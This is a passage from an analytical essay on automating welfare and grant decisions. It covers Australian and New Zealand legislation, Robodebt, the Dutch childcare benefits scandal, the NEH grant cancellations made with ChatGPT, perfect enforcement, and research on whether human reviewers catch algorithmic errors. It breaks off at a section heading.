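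These replies still leave a good case for limiting what agencies do with predictions. An agency can reasonably use a prediction to choose whom to offer help or, with more care, whose file an official opens first. It shouldn't take away someone's income because of a prediction when it could find out what she has actually done. The same limit applies to a score that estimates whether she has undeclared earnings. Although those earnings are in the present, the model still infers her conduct from other people's, whereas asking for her payslips would produce evidence about her own.

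### Decisions that the arguments leave alone

These objections do not apply to a program that multiplies hours by a pay rate. Brennan, Sacher and Santow (2026), in *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment*, imagine a benefit for anyone listed as an Australian citizen in a certain database. An official who looks up the name exercises no real discretion, so the claimant loses nothing if a computer looks it up instead. The same is true of comparing a date of birth with the pension age. In both cases the law makes only one fact about the person relevant, the agency can state its reason in a line, and no one has to predict what the person will do.

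A single claim can include some steps that require judgement and others that don't. Comparing a date of birth with the pension age takes no judgement, but a refugee's papers may say 1 January only because nobody recorded the real date, and someone then has to judge how old she is. Ruth's claim requires arithmetic to add up her income and judgement to decide whether a refusal would cause serious hardship.

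Automated arithmetic can go badly wrong too. Brennan and colleagues cite an audit of the system that calculates Australian pension rates. The audit estimated underpayments of $1.33 billion and overpayments of $3.67 billion over three years. Wrong facts can cause errors of this size as easily as wrong code. In either case the objection is to the errors, and an agency could answer it by fixing them.

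### Australia's disability law

In May 2026 the Australian government introduced the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill, which would let computer systems make "evaluative determinations". The term covers exercising a discretion, making an evaluative judgement and forming a state of mind, according to the government's explanatory memorandum, quoted by iTnews. (Statutes often require an official to be "satisfied" of something, which is a state of mind.) Brennan and colleagues at the Human Technology Institute in Sydney know of no earlier Australian law that expressly let automated systems make discretionary decisions.

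The government described its aims more modestly. Its memorandum said that the automation clauses would help the scheme provide "high quality, efficient and timely services". The July fact sheet from the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing says the NDIA can use computers for "some administrative tasks, such as processing claims and payments". The arguments against automating judgements do not apply to much of that work. Still, there may be a practical case for the wider wording. Suppose the law says the agency must be satisfied that a carer did the work before it pays her invoice. Being satisfied is a state of mind, so if the power to automate excluded every decision that requires one, an official would have to handle each invoice. The scheme had about 774,000 participants in March, according to the Parliamentary Library's *Bills Digest No. 65, 2025-26* (2026), so people could wait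 a long time for small sums.

But the agency also makes decisions that nobody has a formula for. It funds a support only if it finds it "reasonable and necessary". Under an August 2026 amendment, it must consider the risk of harm to family relationships if it doesn't fund the support (Department of Health, Disability and Ageing, *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)*, 2026). To apply that test, someone may have to judge how long a mother can go on lifting her teenage son every night before the family breaks down.

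The agency has tried to standardise such decisions before. In 2021 it proposed using assessment scores to assign each person one of 400 template budgets, partly to help people who lacked a good set of recent medical reports. Critics called this "robo-planning", and the government shelved it. In December 2025 the agency said that trained staff, "real people", would always approve plans. *Dubbo mum petitions parliament as AI decision-making looms in NDIS*, in Dubbo Photo News, reports both this promise and a Guardian story about an internal briefing, which suggested that computers would generate the plans and staff would be unable to amend them. If the briefing was right, the decisions would be automated even though staff approved them, because staff could not choose a different budget.

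Brennan and colleagues see benefits in automating the scheme carefully. They asked Parliament to generally bar computers from exercising discretion or making evaluative judgements, except where the discretion clearly benefits the person. Under that rule, a program could approve the carer's invoice but not use discretion to refuse it. They also objected to limits on review of automated decisions and to a clause that let the minister open further parts of the law to automation without a new Act.

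Parliament passed the bill on 19 August 2026 and it became law the next day, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Introduction into parliament*. Under the bill as introduced, the automation clauses were to begin on the seventh day after assent, which was 27 August. A July amendment requires the agency to publish details of certain automated arrangements at least seven days before they start, and an independent review of the whole reform is due in 2029. The government's summaries of its July and August amendments include no new limit on evaluative determinations, so the agency will largely decide for itself whether to automate plans as well as invoices.

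The new law also makes the opponents' case harder. The narrow argument from individual justice relied on the legislature having asked for a judgement, but the legislature has now allowed a computer to supply it. Opponents therefore have to argue that Parliament chose wrongly, because some judgements need a person whatever the statute says. That case depends more heavily on the arguments about legitimacy and prediction.

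### New Zealand's benefits law

New Zealand's government has promised not to automate welfare decisions that require discretion. Parliament passed the Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill at the end of May 2026. In the New Zealand Government's *Improving welfare system efficiency* (2026), the minister, Louise Upston, said that her ministry makes millions of decisions a year, many of them straightforward, and that automating those would give case managers more time with clients. Automation would apply "where decisions are straightforward and do not require discretion". She added that the bill strengthened existing safeguards on bias, transparency and human oversight.

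Critics describe a much wider power. The Green Party (2026) says the bill allows automation of "any and all decisions on benefits". Its spokesperson, Ricardo Menéndez March, objected that a computer can't judge how much help a family needs to eat that week, or tell when the rules don't suit a case. The PSA (2026), a public service union that is also fighting job cuts, complains that the government rushed the bill through under urgency, a procedure that shortens parliamentary scrutiny. The minister and the Greens could both be right if the law permits more automation than she intends to use. Claimants would then depend on her promise to limit it, which a later minister need not keep.

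Automation could also spread gradually. *Algorithmic Government* (Henderson and Scrimgeour, 2026), a paper from a New Zealand think tank, favours automating routine administration but warns that authority over decisions may pass unnoticed from people to opaque systems.

Even if the ministry keeps the promise, somebody has to decide which cases are straightforward. Suppose a woman's income, rent and address all match the ministry's records, but she has just taken in her sister's three children. If the form has no place for that fact, her claim will look routine. A ban on automating discretion won't help her, because the program never reaches a step that anyone has labelled discretionary. The ministry could ask every claimant whether anything else has changed and send those who answer yes to a case manager, though this would use up some of the time automation was supposed to save.

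## Objections to a policy and objections to automating it

A New Zealander who dislikes the new benefits law may think that the benefit rules are too strict, that software shouldn't apply them, or both. People tend to make these complaints together, and after a scandal the press often blames an algorithm for everything. But the complaints call for different remedies. Someone whose income a program has miscounted needs the agency to repair its software, while people excluded by a strict rule need the legislature to relax it.

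### A test with two questions

Two thought experiments can separate objections to a policy from objections to automating it. In the first, careful officials with enough time for every case carry out the same policy by hand. If the objection remains, it is at least partly an objection to the policy. In the second, the agency uses the same software in the same way, but to carry out a policy that the objector supports. If the objection remains, it is at least partly an objection to the automation. "Policy" here includes an agency's own methods and instructions as well as the statute, because an agency can adopt a bad method under a good statute.

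A charity might say that the $500 weekly limit on the hardship allowance, which Ruth the hospital cleaner applied for, is too low. That is an objection to the policy, since careful officials would turn away the same people. The charity would not object to a program that applied a $700 limit, so it should ask for a change in the law rather than better software. Ruth's complaint is about the program, which counted her two weeks' pay of $920 as one week's income. An official who looked at her payslip would have got it right. The program would still have refused her under a $700 limit, so the agency should repair the system and can leave the law alone.

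Someone who objects to both the policy and its automation needs both remedies. Raising the limit to $700 would leave the count wrong, and a woman who earns $510 would get no help if only the count were corrected.

An objection can also be to the combination of a policy and its automation, in which case changing either one removes it. A driver may accept wardens who enforce a two-hour parking limit, and accept cameras that are used to fine people for speeding past a school, but resent a camera that is used to fine everyone who parks for two hours and one minute. The council could keep both the limit and the camera and resolve the objection by allowing ten minutes' grace.

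The test imagines careful officials only to find out whether a fault lies in the policy or in automating it, so it doesn't show whether an agency would do better with real officials or with software. It applies to one objection at a time, because two people may object to the same system for different reasons.

### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government used a scheme known as Robodebt to reclaim welfare payments it believed it had overpaid. By law, most working-age payments depended on what a person earned each fortnight. But the welfare agency took the income employers had reported to the tax office, often for a whole year, and spread it evenly across the fortnights. Suppose a student earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the rest. Her income for the year was $26,000, which averages $1,000 a fortnight. The agency would conclude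 that she had earned $1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights she was on benefits, though she had truthfully reported earning nothing, and would send her a bill.

In November 2019 the Federal Court declared, with the government's consent, that a debt based on such an average was not valid, because a decision-maker couldn't conclude from an average that the person owed anything. Justice Bernard Murphy, who approved a settlement in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth* in 2021, estimated that the government had unlawfully claimed about $1.76 billion from some 433,000 people. It had collected about $751 million of that. The royal commission that reported in 2023 called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It also found that lawyers in the social services department had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging did not fit the legislation.

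The objection to averaging would still apply if careful officials did the calculation. An official who divided by 26 would produce the same false debt, and officials did process cases by hand in the scheme's first year. The agency's method was at fault. The Act already required the right calculation, so Parliament didn't need to change the law. Changing it could have made things worse, because a law that permitted averaging would have made the student's false debt lawful.

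The second objection was to the removal of human checks. Officials had previously done much of the work of establishing what a person earned, for instance by asking her employer. Under the online system that started in 2016, the agency asked her to explain the discrepancy herself, sometimes for jobs she had left years earlier. If she didn't reply or couldn't find the payslips, the program generally calculated the debt from the average, and no official checked it. The same process would still make errors under a policy that most people support, recovering only real overpayments based on actual fortnightly pay. It would bill people who had moved house and never saw the letter, and it would repeat the known mistake of counting one job twice because the employer's name appeared differently in two sets of records. So Robodebt needed both a lawful method and a process in which somebody established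 the facts before the agency demanded money.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch state pays parents part of the cost of childcare in advance and settles the account later. For years the tax authority read the law as all-or-nothing, and the country's highest administrative court upheld that reading. If a year's care cost €12,000 and the state advanced €10,000, a mother who could prove that she had paid only €1,500 of her €2,000 share might have to repay the whole €10,000. In October 2019 the court changed its interpretation and held that the authority could reclaim a proportionate amount. By then tens of thousands of parents had suffered, and many were deep in debt. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee reported in *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice") that the tax authority, ministers, parliament and the courts had all contributed to the harm. The government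 resigned the following month.

The authority also used a model trained on past cases to score applications for risk, and staff examined those with the highest scores. From 2016 to 2018, one of the model's inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The Dutch Data Protection Authority found in 2020 that this use of citizenship was unlawful and discriminatory.

All-or-nothing recovery would have ruined families even without the model, and officials and judges applied it for years. The objection to the model also holds under a better policy. If the authority had reclaimed only the missing €500 share, or a fair proportion of the benefit, parents without Dutch citizenship would each have lost less money, but they would still have faced more investigations than others with similar claims. Fixing only the policy or only the model would therefore have left a serious wrong in place.

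Many accounts of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal put too much of the blame on the algorithm. The Dutch National Ombudsman's 2017 report concerns 232 families whose payments the tax authority had stopped because its fraud team suspected the childminding agency they used. Officials had picked out that group. The model's use of citizenship was also partly a policy about whom to suspect, although no statute contained it. Somebody chose to include citizenship, and even without software a manager could have told staff to check foreigners first.

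### Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework

The objection to the Australian payment cancellations applies only to the automated system. Parliament gave officials a discretion in 2022, but nobody updated the system to match. Careful officials applying the amended law would have considered each person's circumstances before cancelling a payment, so the unlawful cancellations would not have happened. The outdated software would have failed to carry out any policy that required this step, even a humane one.

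Part of the reason nobody coded the extra step was that the amendment was not intended to make agencies rework their systems, according to iTnews' *Job seekers had payments cancelled unlawfully by gov IT system*. The department had apparently hoped to avoid that rework, but it was the only remedy that would work, because officials can't use their discretion if the program acts before they do. Nobody noticed the error until September 2023, almost a year and a half after the change, when outside lawyers came across it while advising on something else. The department then took nearly ten months to pause the cancellations. Faults like this would harm people under any policy, and iTnews counts five IT-related errors going back to 2018. An unpublished review by the consultancy Deloitte in June 2025 also found that the computer system had become increasingly unstable.

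The Commonwealth Ombudsman made seven recommendations, and its *Ombudsman uncovers adverse and systematic impacts of automation in TCF* (2025) reports that both agencies accepted them. They include setting up processes to ensure that decisions are lawful and correcting automation errors quickly. A second report followed that December, and DEWR's *Secretary's statement in response to Ombudsman's report* (2025) records that the department again accepted the recommendations that concerned it.

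Welfare groups wanted more than that. The Australian Council of Social Service (ACOSS), a national body for community organisations, called on the government to immediately stop using the framework against people on income support in *Damaging compliance system must stop immediately after damning Ombudsman report* (2025). Advocates described the scheme as "unlawful, harsh and unfair", according to Michael West Media's *Shadows of robodebt as welfare unlawfully cancelled* (2025). Adding the missing step would address the charge that the scheme was unlawful but not the charge that it was harsh, because an official who carefully considers everything and then cancels the payment still leaves a poor person without an income. *Urgent employment services reform needed to address compliance failings*, from the Australian charity BSL, points out that thousands of people were still having payments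 suspended every quarter after the cancellations had paused. Even if the government carried out all seven recommendations, these groups would still have reason to object. The remaining dispute would be about whether the state should withdraw subsistence payments as a penalty, which evidence about software can't settle.

### The humanities grants

In early April 2025 the US government cancelled more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million, that the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) had already awarded to scholars, museums and others. The grants were largely chosen by two men in their twenties from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a body the president had created that January to cut spending. They wanted to end grants connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), among others. The federal judge who heard the case described how they did it in *American Council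 of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (McMahon, 2026).

NEH staff first rated grants by hand for their connection with DEI and related subjects. One of the DOGE men, Justin Fox, then looked for more grants to cancel among those the staff had marked "not applicable". He gave ChatGPT the short description of each grant and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told it to answer yes or no, with an explanation, in fewer than 120 characters. Fox didn't define DEI or know how ChatGPT would interpret the term. He copied the answers into the lists of grants to cancel. Neither he nor the other DOGE man read the grant applications.

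ChatGPT answered yes for a whaling museum that wanted to offer visitors an "inclusive" experience, and for a history of how the plastics industry influenced city building codes. It also answered yes for a discussion series about Chinese American veterans, but no for one for veterans in West Texas. The NEH's acting chairman asked DOGE to spare grants where the stated reason showed no link to DEI. The two men refused and sent the termination letters under his name.

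On 7 May 2026 McMahon ruled the cancellations unlawful on three grounds. The government had punished grant holders for the viewpoints it saw in their work and for their perceived association with the previous administration, which the First Amendment forbids. It had used race, religion, sex and other protected characteristics to choose which grants to cancel, which violated equal protection. And DOGE had no legal authority over the grants, because Congress had given that authority to the NEH's chair.

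The finding on viewpoints would stand even if careful officials had done all the work. McMahon treated the staff's ratings as part of the same unconstitutional purpose, and wrote that it didn't matter whether the classifications were coherent. A model that never mistook a whaling museum for a diversity programme would have made the government's selection more accurate, but the selection would still have been unlawful. DOGE's lack of authority also didn't depend on its use of software. A more careful official might have avoided some of the discrimination behind the equal protection finding, but not if they shared Fox's idea of DEI. Fox had searched the descriptions for words such as "tribal" and "gay" before he used ChatGPT, and he later agreed under questioning that a documentary about a massacre of Black Americans counted as DEI because it concerned one race. The acting chairman disagreed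 with him about that film.

There is also a good objection to the method. Even an agency that used it for an acceptable purpose, such as finding grant holders who had broken their terms, would cancel grants based on unchecked one-line answers to an undefined question. The court did not rule on this objection. McMahon left undecided the plaintiffs' claim that the government acted arbitrarily by cancelling grants in bulk without considering each one, partly because recent Supreme Court orders had made it uncertain whether her court could hear it. So the judgment doesn't prohibit agencies from using a language model to review grants, or establish how carefully they must check its answers.

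The government argued that any discrimination by viewpoint came from ChatGPT. McMahon replied that DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt and adopted the answers, so the classifications were "the Government's own for constitutional purposes". Neither Fox nor the government could point to a case in which Fox had disagreed with ChatGPT and kept a grant. On this reasoning, officials can't escape an objection to their policy by blaming their software.

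Ascher (2026), in *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI*, concludes from the case that language models are tools that agencies can use prudently or irresponsibly. He recommends that agencies use them only where an accountable official can check the work. This advice is sensible, but it addresses the objection to the method, on which the court did not rule. He also notes that the exchange with ChatGPT left unusually plain evidence of the government's motive. Officials who share an unlawful aim may never write it down, but Fox had to type his into a prompt. The court's remedy addressed the objection to the policy. It permanently barred the government from giving effect to the cancellations, and the NEH has begun to restore the grants, according to the Free Speech Center's *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*.

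### When automating a policy changes it

The test requires keeping the policy fixed while changing who carries it out. This is sometimes impossible, because the policy people live under includes how officials enforce it.

Suppose claimants break a reporting rule 200,000 times a year. By law, each breach carries a penalty, but officials have other work and penalise only 5 per cent, or 10,000. The agency then installs software that detects and penalises every breach, so penalties rise to 200,000 although the law's text is the same. If "the policy" means the text, careful officials with unlimited time would also impose 200,000 penalties, so the objection is to the law. If it means the practice that claimants and officials were used to, careful officials would impose 10,000, so the objection is to the automation. Asking what careful officials would do therefore gives opposite answers depending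 on what "policy" means, and nothing in the case shows which meaning is right.

The change is greater still where penalties build up, as in the Australian framework, which took away a person's payment at the third penalty. If each breach has an independent 5 per cent chance of a penalty, someone who commits three breaches has a 1 in 8,000 chance of receiving three penalties (0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05). With the software, all three penalties are certain. A legislature that wrote such a rule when officials overlooked most breaches may have expected it to affect only a few defiant people, but with the software, anyone who misses three appointments loses their payment.

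Legal scholars call this perfect enforcement. Jonathan Zittrain (*The Future of the Internet*, 2008) observed that some objections to it are really objections to the underlying law, which people tolerate because the authorities enforce it loosely. He also warned that thorough enforcement applies a mistake in the law more widely and makes it harder to escape. *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (Hartzog, Conti and colleagues, 2015) argues that the time and effort enforcement takes help protect people from too much of it, and that governments should keep some of that inefficiency when they automate. An agency could follow this advice by letting software detect breaches but requiring an official to start each penalty. If officials can start only 10,000 penalties a year, they have to choose which breaches deserve one.

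Automation can also lead to a policy that nobody would otherwise have paid for. Suppose it costs $200 in staff time to check one claimant's old earnings, and a check recovers $60 on average. No treasury would approve checking everybody. If software does it for $1, the agency gains $59 a check and has a reason to examine every claim of the past decade. The thought experiment with careful officials then describes a programme that could never have existed. Robodebt came close to this. By late 2016 the agency was sending about 20,000 notices a week, roughly as many as it had previously handled in a year. It achieved part of the saving only by passing the work of finding old payslips to the people it accused.

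The grant cancellations may have been possible without ChatGPT. NEH staff had already rated the grants by hand, and the word searches needed no AI. ChatGPT mainly let two people with no knowledge of the humanities attach a reason to over a thousand grants within about three weeks.

Coding a rule can change it too, because a program needs exact instructions and the law may contain only a vague phrase. To automate a test of "serious hardship", somebody has to define it as something like "less than $100 left after rent", and the program then applies only that definition. Even a numerical rule leaves such choices open. *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* (Shay, Hartzog and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment in which 52 programmers wrote software to issue speeding tickets from the recorded speeds of a car on an hour's commute. Some programs issued no tickets, while others issued one for every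 reading above the limit. The programmers had to decide whether a driver who stays over the limit for a minute has broken the law once or sixty times, a question drivers and police had never needed to settle.

*Technological Due Process* (Citron, 2008) describes how programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into Colorado's benefits system, and argues that such coding can amount to making new policy without the public notice and comment that new rules normally require. The Australian rule on "reasonable" attempts to contact a disabled person also turned a vague word into a number, but it was published, so people could read and criticise it. The objection to a programmer's choice is therefore partly about who made it and how. An agency can answer that part by publishing the coded version and having somebody with legal authority approve it.

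The language model applied whatever meaning of "DEI" it happened to produce for each description, because Fox's prompt did not set one meaning that everybody could see and dispute. This is why the two projects on veterans got different answers. Hand-written rules may give a vague term a fixed meaning that is wrong, but a lawyer can find the line of code and change it.

### Whether leniency deserves protection

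Defenders of automation reply that the old leniency was itself unfair, much like the differences between asylum judges. If offices penalise 5 per cent of breaches on average, one may penalise 1 per cent and another 12. The American legal scholar Kenneth Culp Davis wrote in *Discretionary Justice* (1969) that "the power to be lenient is the power to discriminate." Joh (2007), in *Discretionless Policing*, argues for automating traffic enforcement on similar grounds. American police can stop almost any driver for some minor offence, which lets them choose whom to stop by race. If cameras ticketed every speeding car, police could no longer use speeding as a pretext for those stops.

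This is a strong reply, and it defeats the argument that the 190,000 breaches should stay unpunished simply because claimants were used to that. But officials may overlook a breach because they are short of staff, because they like the claimant, or because they know she was in hospital that day. Software that penalises every breach removes the allowance for illness along with the favouritism, though an agency has good reason to remove only the favouritism.

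The agency could write exceptions for good excuses into the rule. Suppose 30,000 of the breaches involve illness, a cancelled bus or something else that most people would excuse. If the program can recognise all of them, it will impose 170,000 penalties, still 17 times as many as before. To keep the total burden the same, the legislature would also have to reduce the penalty. If officials used to impose 10,000 penalties of $400 a year, claimants lost $4 million a year, or about $24 for each of the 170,000 breaches. Many claimants would be better off with a small, predictable penalty than with a slight risk of losing $400, and people would probably commit fewer breaches if they knew they would be penalised for each one. So a government can automate enforcement without making the law harsher, but only if it also changes the law. The agency would still need an official to hear unforeseen excuses.

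A bolder version of the reply holds that strict enforcement is healthy because it makes a bad law unbearable. In 1869 President Ulysses Grant called strict execution the surest way to get a bad law repealed. This may be true of speeding fines, which fall on judges and newspaper editors as well as everyone else. The Dutch experience suggests it is much less true of benefits. The authorities strictly enforced all-or-nothing recovery against parents with little money or influence, and years passed before anyone with the power to stop it did.

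The reply shows that leniency should rest on reasons the department is prepared to state, but not that the department may move to full enforcement on its own authority, as though it were only buying new equipment. Before it switches the software on, the department can estimate how many penalties it will issue under the same law and compare that with last year's number. If the estimate is 200,000 and last year's figure was 10,000, the minister should take both to Parliament and ask whether it meant the law to have this effect.

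## Whether human oversight catches the machine's errors

Many of the safeguards described so far rely on an official to notice when the software is wrong and change the result. Lawmakers often let an agency use software for serious decisions on condition that a person takes part, but they seldom ask for evidence that the person improves the decisions.

### What the law requires

The best-known rule is Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree. Software may still decide alone if a contract with the person makes that necessary, if they explicitly consent, or if EU or national law authorises it and protects their interests. The last exception matters most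 to governments, because a legislature can write the authorisation itself.

The word "solely" leaves a gap, because the agency can say that a person took part even if an official clicks "confirm" on Ruth's refusal without opening her file. European regulators say that a token gesture doesn't count. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice went further in a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA, holding that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. By the same reasoning, a benefits agency whose officials nearly always follow a score may be making automated decisions, regardless of its official procedures.

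Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop it. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow a system too readily. Another article requires the agency using the system to assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. These duties, which don't yet apply to benefits systems, set no minimum for how many wrong outputs an overseer must catch.

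The United Kingdom kept Article 22 when it left the EU, then loosened it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Software alone may now make most significant decisions if the organisation tells the person, lets her respond and contest the decision, and gives her a human review if she asks. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive information such as health records, including those on many disability claims. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it, and ministers can specify by regulation what counts.

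For most decisions, British law now provides for human review after the machine has decided. Green objects to relying on this kind of right because people have to request the review after the decision has already harmed them, and many lack the means or knowledge to do so.

### Green's case against relying on reviewers

Green collected 41 policy documents from around the world that say what people should do when a government uses an algorithm. They include 23 passed or proposed laws, eight pieces of official guidance and ten documents about American risk scores in criminal justice and child protection. Twenty of the 41 restrict decisions made solely by software. Fourteen emphasise that officials keep their discretion, and seven say that human input must be "meaningful". Green argues that none of these approaches is likely to protect people.

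A restriction on solely automated decisions misses many of the systems that cause public anger, because a person already makes the final decision in courts and child protection agencies. Leaving officials their discretion helps only if they can tell wrong outputs from right ones, and much of the research Green reviews suggests that they can't do so reliably. When London's police tested live facial recognition, officers judged the computer's matches correct three times as often as they actually were. American judges, by contrast, frequently override a tool's recommendation to release someone, which raises the number of people in jail, and they have often been harsher to Black defendants than to white defendants with the same score.

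The documents that call for meaningful human input don't define it, but they suggest that reviewers should be free to disagree with the algorithm, understand it and weigh everything relevant. Judges are already free to disagree. Explanations of an algorithm's output can make people trust it more even when it is wrong. In one experiment, this happened even though the explanations had nothing to do with how the algorithm worked. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it. In experiments, people who saw a risk score gave risk more weight than they otherwise would have, apparently without noticing.

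In her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a more general reason to doubt that staff will catch a machine's errors. An organisation buys a machine because it outperforms the staff, then asks the same staff to spot the machine's mistakes. Judging someone else's prediction can be harder than making one's own.

Green finds a similar confusion in *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing. The court required judges to use their own discretion, and it upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that a score can't improve sentences without changing some of them, so one that changes none is useless. His argument is weaker than he suggests, since a score might affect borderline sentences without deciding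 any of them by itself. But the court would then have needed to know whether it changed them for the better.

Green also argues that human oversight gives agencies false security and lets their leaders escape blame. Detroit police arrested an innocent Black man after a facial recognition system wrongly matched him to a suspect. The companies behind the system blamed its users, and the police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work". Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time, and he and the companies had given it to officers. Austria's employment service praised its jobseeker algorithm for objectivity and precision, then defended it against critics as a mere "second opinion". An agency that argues this way can take credit for the software's successes while blaming staff for its errors.

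Even perfect human review wouldn't answer every objection. If police use facial recognition to track protesters, a reviewer who removes every false match only makes the tracking more accurate.

The evidence for Green's first charge is more mixed than his conclusion implies. Much of it comes from experiments in which members of the public made predictions about strangers. Whether an override counts as a mistake also depends on the standard used, because a judge who departs from a risk score may have considered something the score wasn't meant to measure. In the Dane County bail trial, the judge's own decisions were better than the tool's. Green calls it an open question how good human oversight could become. His review gives agencies strong grounds not to assume that oversight works, but it doesn't show that oversight can't work.

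### Approving the system before anyone uses it

Green's alternative is institutional oversight, in which somebody examines whether the agency should use the system and, if so, on what terms. This oversight has two stages, and the system must pass both before the agency may use it.

The agency first writes a report justifying its plan. It has to rule out uses that would violate basic rights no matter how accurate the algorithm was. It then considers how much discretion the decision requires, and whether rigorous tests show that the algorithm is reliable enough for the stakes. If the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is reliable, the algorithm can do most or all of the work. If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is poor, people should decide alone. In cases between these two, people decide by default, and the algorithm gets a role only if research shows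 that it improves their decisions.

If the plan includes a human reviewer, the agency must also provide evidence that reviewers can do what it expects of them. Green suggests quick, cheap experiments with members of the public, followed by experiments with the officials who will do the job. After launch, the agency should record how staff use the system, for example to see whether they override it more often for one racial group than for another.

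In the second stage the agency publishes the report, and the public or an elected body decides whether to approve it. Green's model for local government is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where since 2018 a department that wants to use surveillance technology has had to explain its plans at a public meeting and get the city council's approval. State and federal agencies could publish their plans for comment, as they already do with new regulations.

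In the first stage, Ruth's agency would test whether officials who see "income $920, over limit" find the payslip that proves the program wrong. If only one in ten finds it, the agency could put the payslip on the same screen and test again. It couldn't simply tell the legislature that an official checks every refusal.

Institutional oversight has weaknesses too. An agency can treat the report as another form to complete, and a council that answers to a majority may approve a system that is harsh on an unpopular minority. Experiments may also overstate how well reviewers catch errors, since an official who knows that researchers are watching will probably catch errors she would miss in her sixtieth file of the day. And a council that approves a system in March can't know that a particular claimant will throw away her phone in June, so someone still has to be able to look at her case. Green's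 proposal therefore works better as a way to decide when and how to use human oversight than as a substitute for it.

### What experiments and case records show

Research on automation bias began in settings such as aviation. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka and colleagues gave students a simulated flying task with gauges that were always accurate. Some students also had an automated aid, which usually alerted them to events but sometimes failed to. Students with the aid missed about 41 per cent of the events it didn't flag, while students who had only the gauges missed about 3 per cent. Missing something because the machine didn't flag it is called an error of omission. An error of commission is following the machine's advice when other evidence shows that it is wrong, as an official would if she refused Ruth's claim with the payslip in front of her.

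Students in a simulator may behave differently from officials, and the best-known test of officials found no automation bias. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, ran three experiments in the Netherlands in which people made decisions about the jobs of fictional teachers. Some were told that a negative prediction came from an algorithm, others that it came from a human expert. In all three experiments, with 605 people, 904 people and 1,345 civil servants respectively, participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. This doesn't show whether they scrutinised either one enough, because people who trusted both too much would have produced the same result.

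The second experiment did find what the researchers call selective adherence. People followed the advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about the teacher's ethnic group, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. The civil servants in the third experiment didn't do this. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the childcare benefits scandal, then recent, had made these civil servants more alert to discrimination. If so, that alertness may fade. Selective adherence would also be hard for an agency to notice, since its officials could override a reasonable share of outputs overall but almost none for one group.

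The most encouraging evidence comes from a technical fault at the child abuse hotline in Allegheny County. For a time, the live system fed some wrong data into its model, so staff saw incorrect scores. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova later calculated the correct scores. Their paper, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), found that staff were less likely to follow the displayed score when it was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval. The staff had heard the caller's allegation and could look up the family's records, so they had other grounds for doubting a score. Green mentions this study in only one clause.

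It shows that experienced staff can catch errors that clash with what they already know about a case, but not that they would catch a fault built into the model itself. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Hao-Fei Cheng, Logan Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) offers some evidence on that. It compared four years of the county's decisions with what the model would have done alone. The gap between the shares of Black and white children whose cases went on to investigation would have been 20 per cent under the model, and staff reduced it to 9 per cent. The smaller gap doesn't prove that staff made better decisions, because nobody knows which children in the uninvestigated families were in danger.

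Later research has mostly been less favourable to reviewers. A study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul and colleagues, 2025), tested 1,400 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany. Some received hiring or lending advice from an AI that discriminated, and others from one designed to be fair. The professionals followed the discriminatory advice as often as the fair advice, so their oversight didn't prevent the discrimination. They worked in the private sector, but officials make similar choices between applicants.

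*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024) helps explain why results differ so much. It pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to do better where people alone had outperformed the AI, and worse where the AI had outperformed them. Allegheny's staff could contribute because they had information that the model lacked.

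Language models may make a reviewer's job harder, because they produce fluent reasons for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested this with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training in using AI. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored about 73 per cent on average, against 85 per cent for the others. ChatGPT has improved since, but the study measured how well doctors detect mistakes, not how often the model makes them.

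An official who reads a language model's summary of a long file is in a worse position than those doctors, who had the whole written case. If the summary leaves out the sentence about a claimant's violent partner, nothing on the screen will seem wrong. The official can be sure only by reading the file, which takes the time the summary was supposed to save. Some officials don't read the file at all, as happened with the cancelled humanities grants.

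### When review adds more errors than it removes

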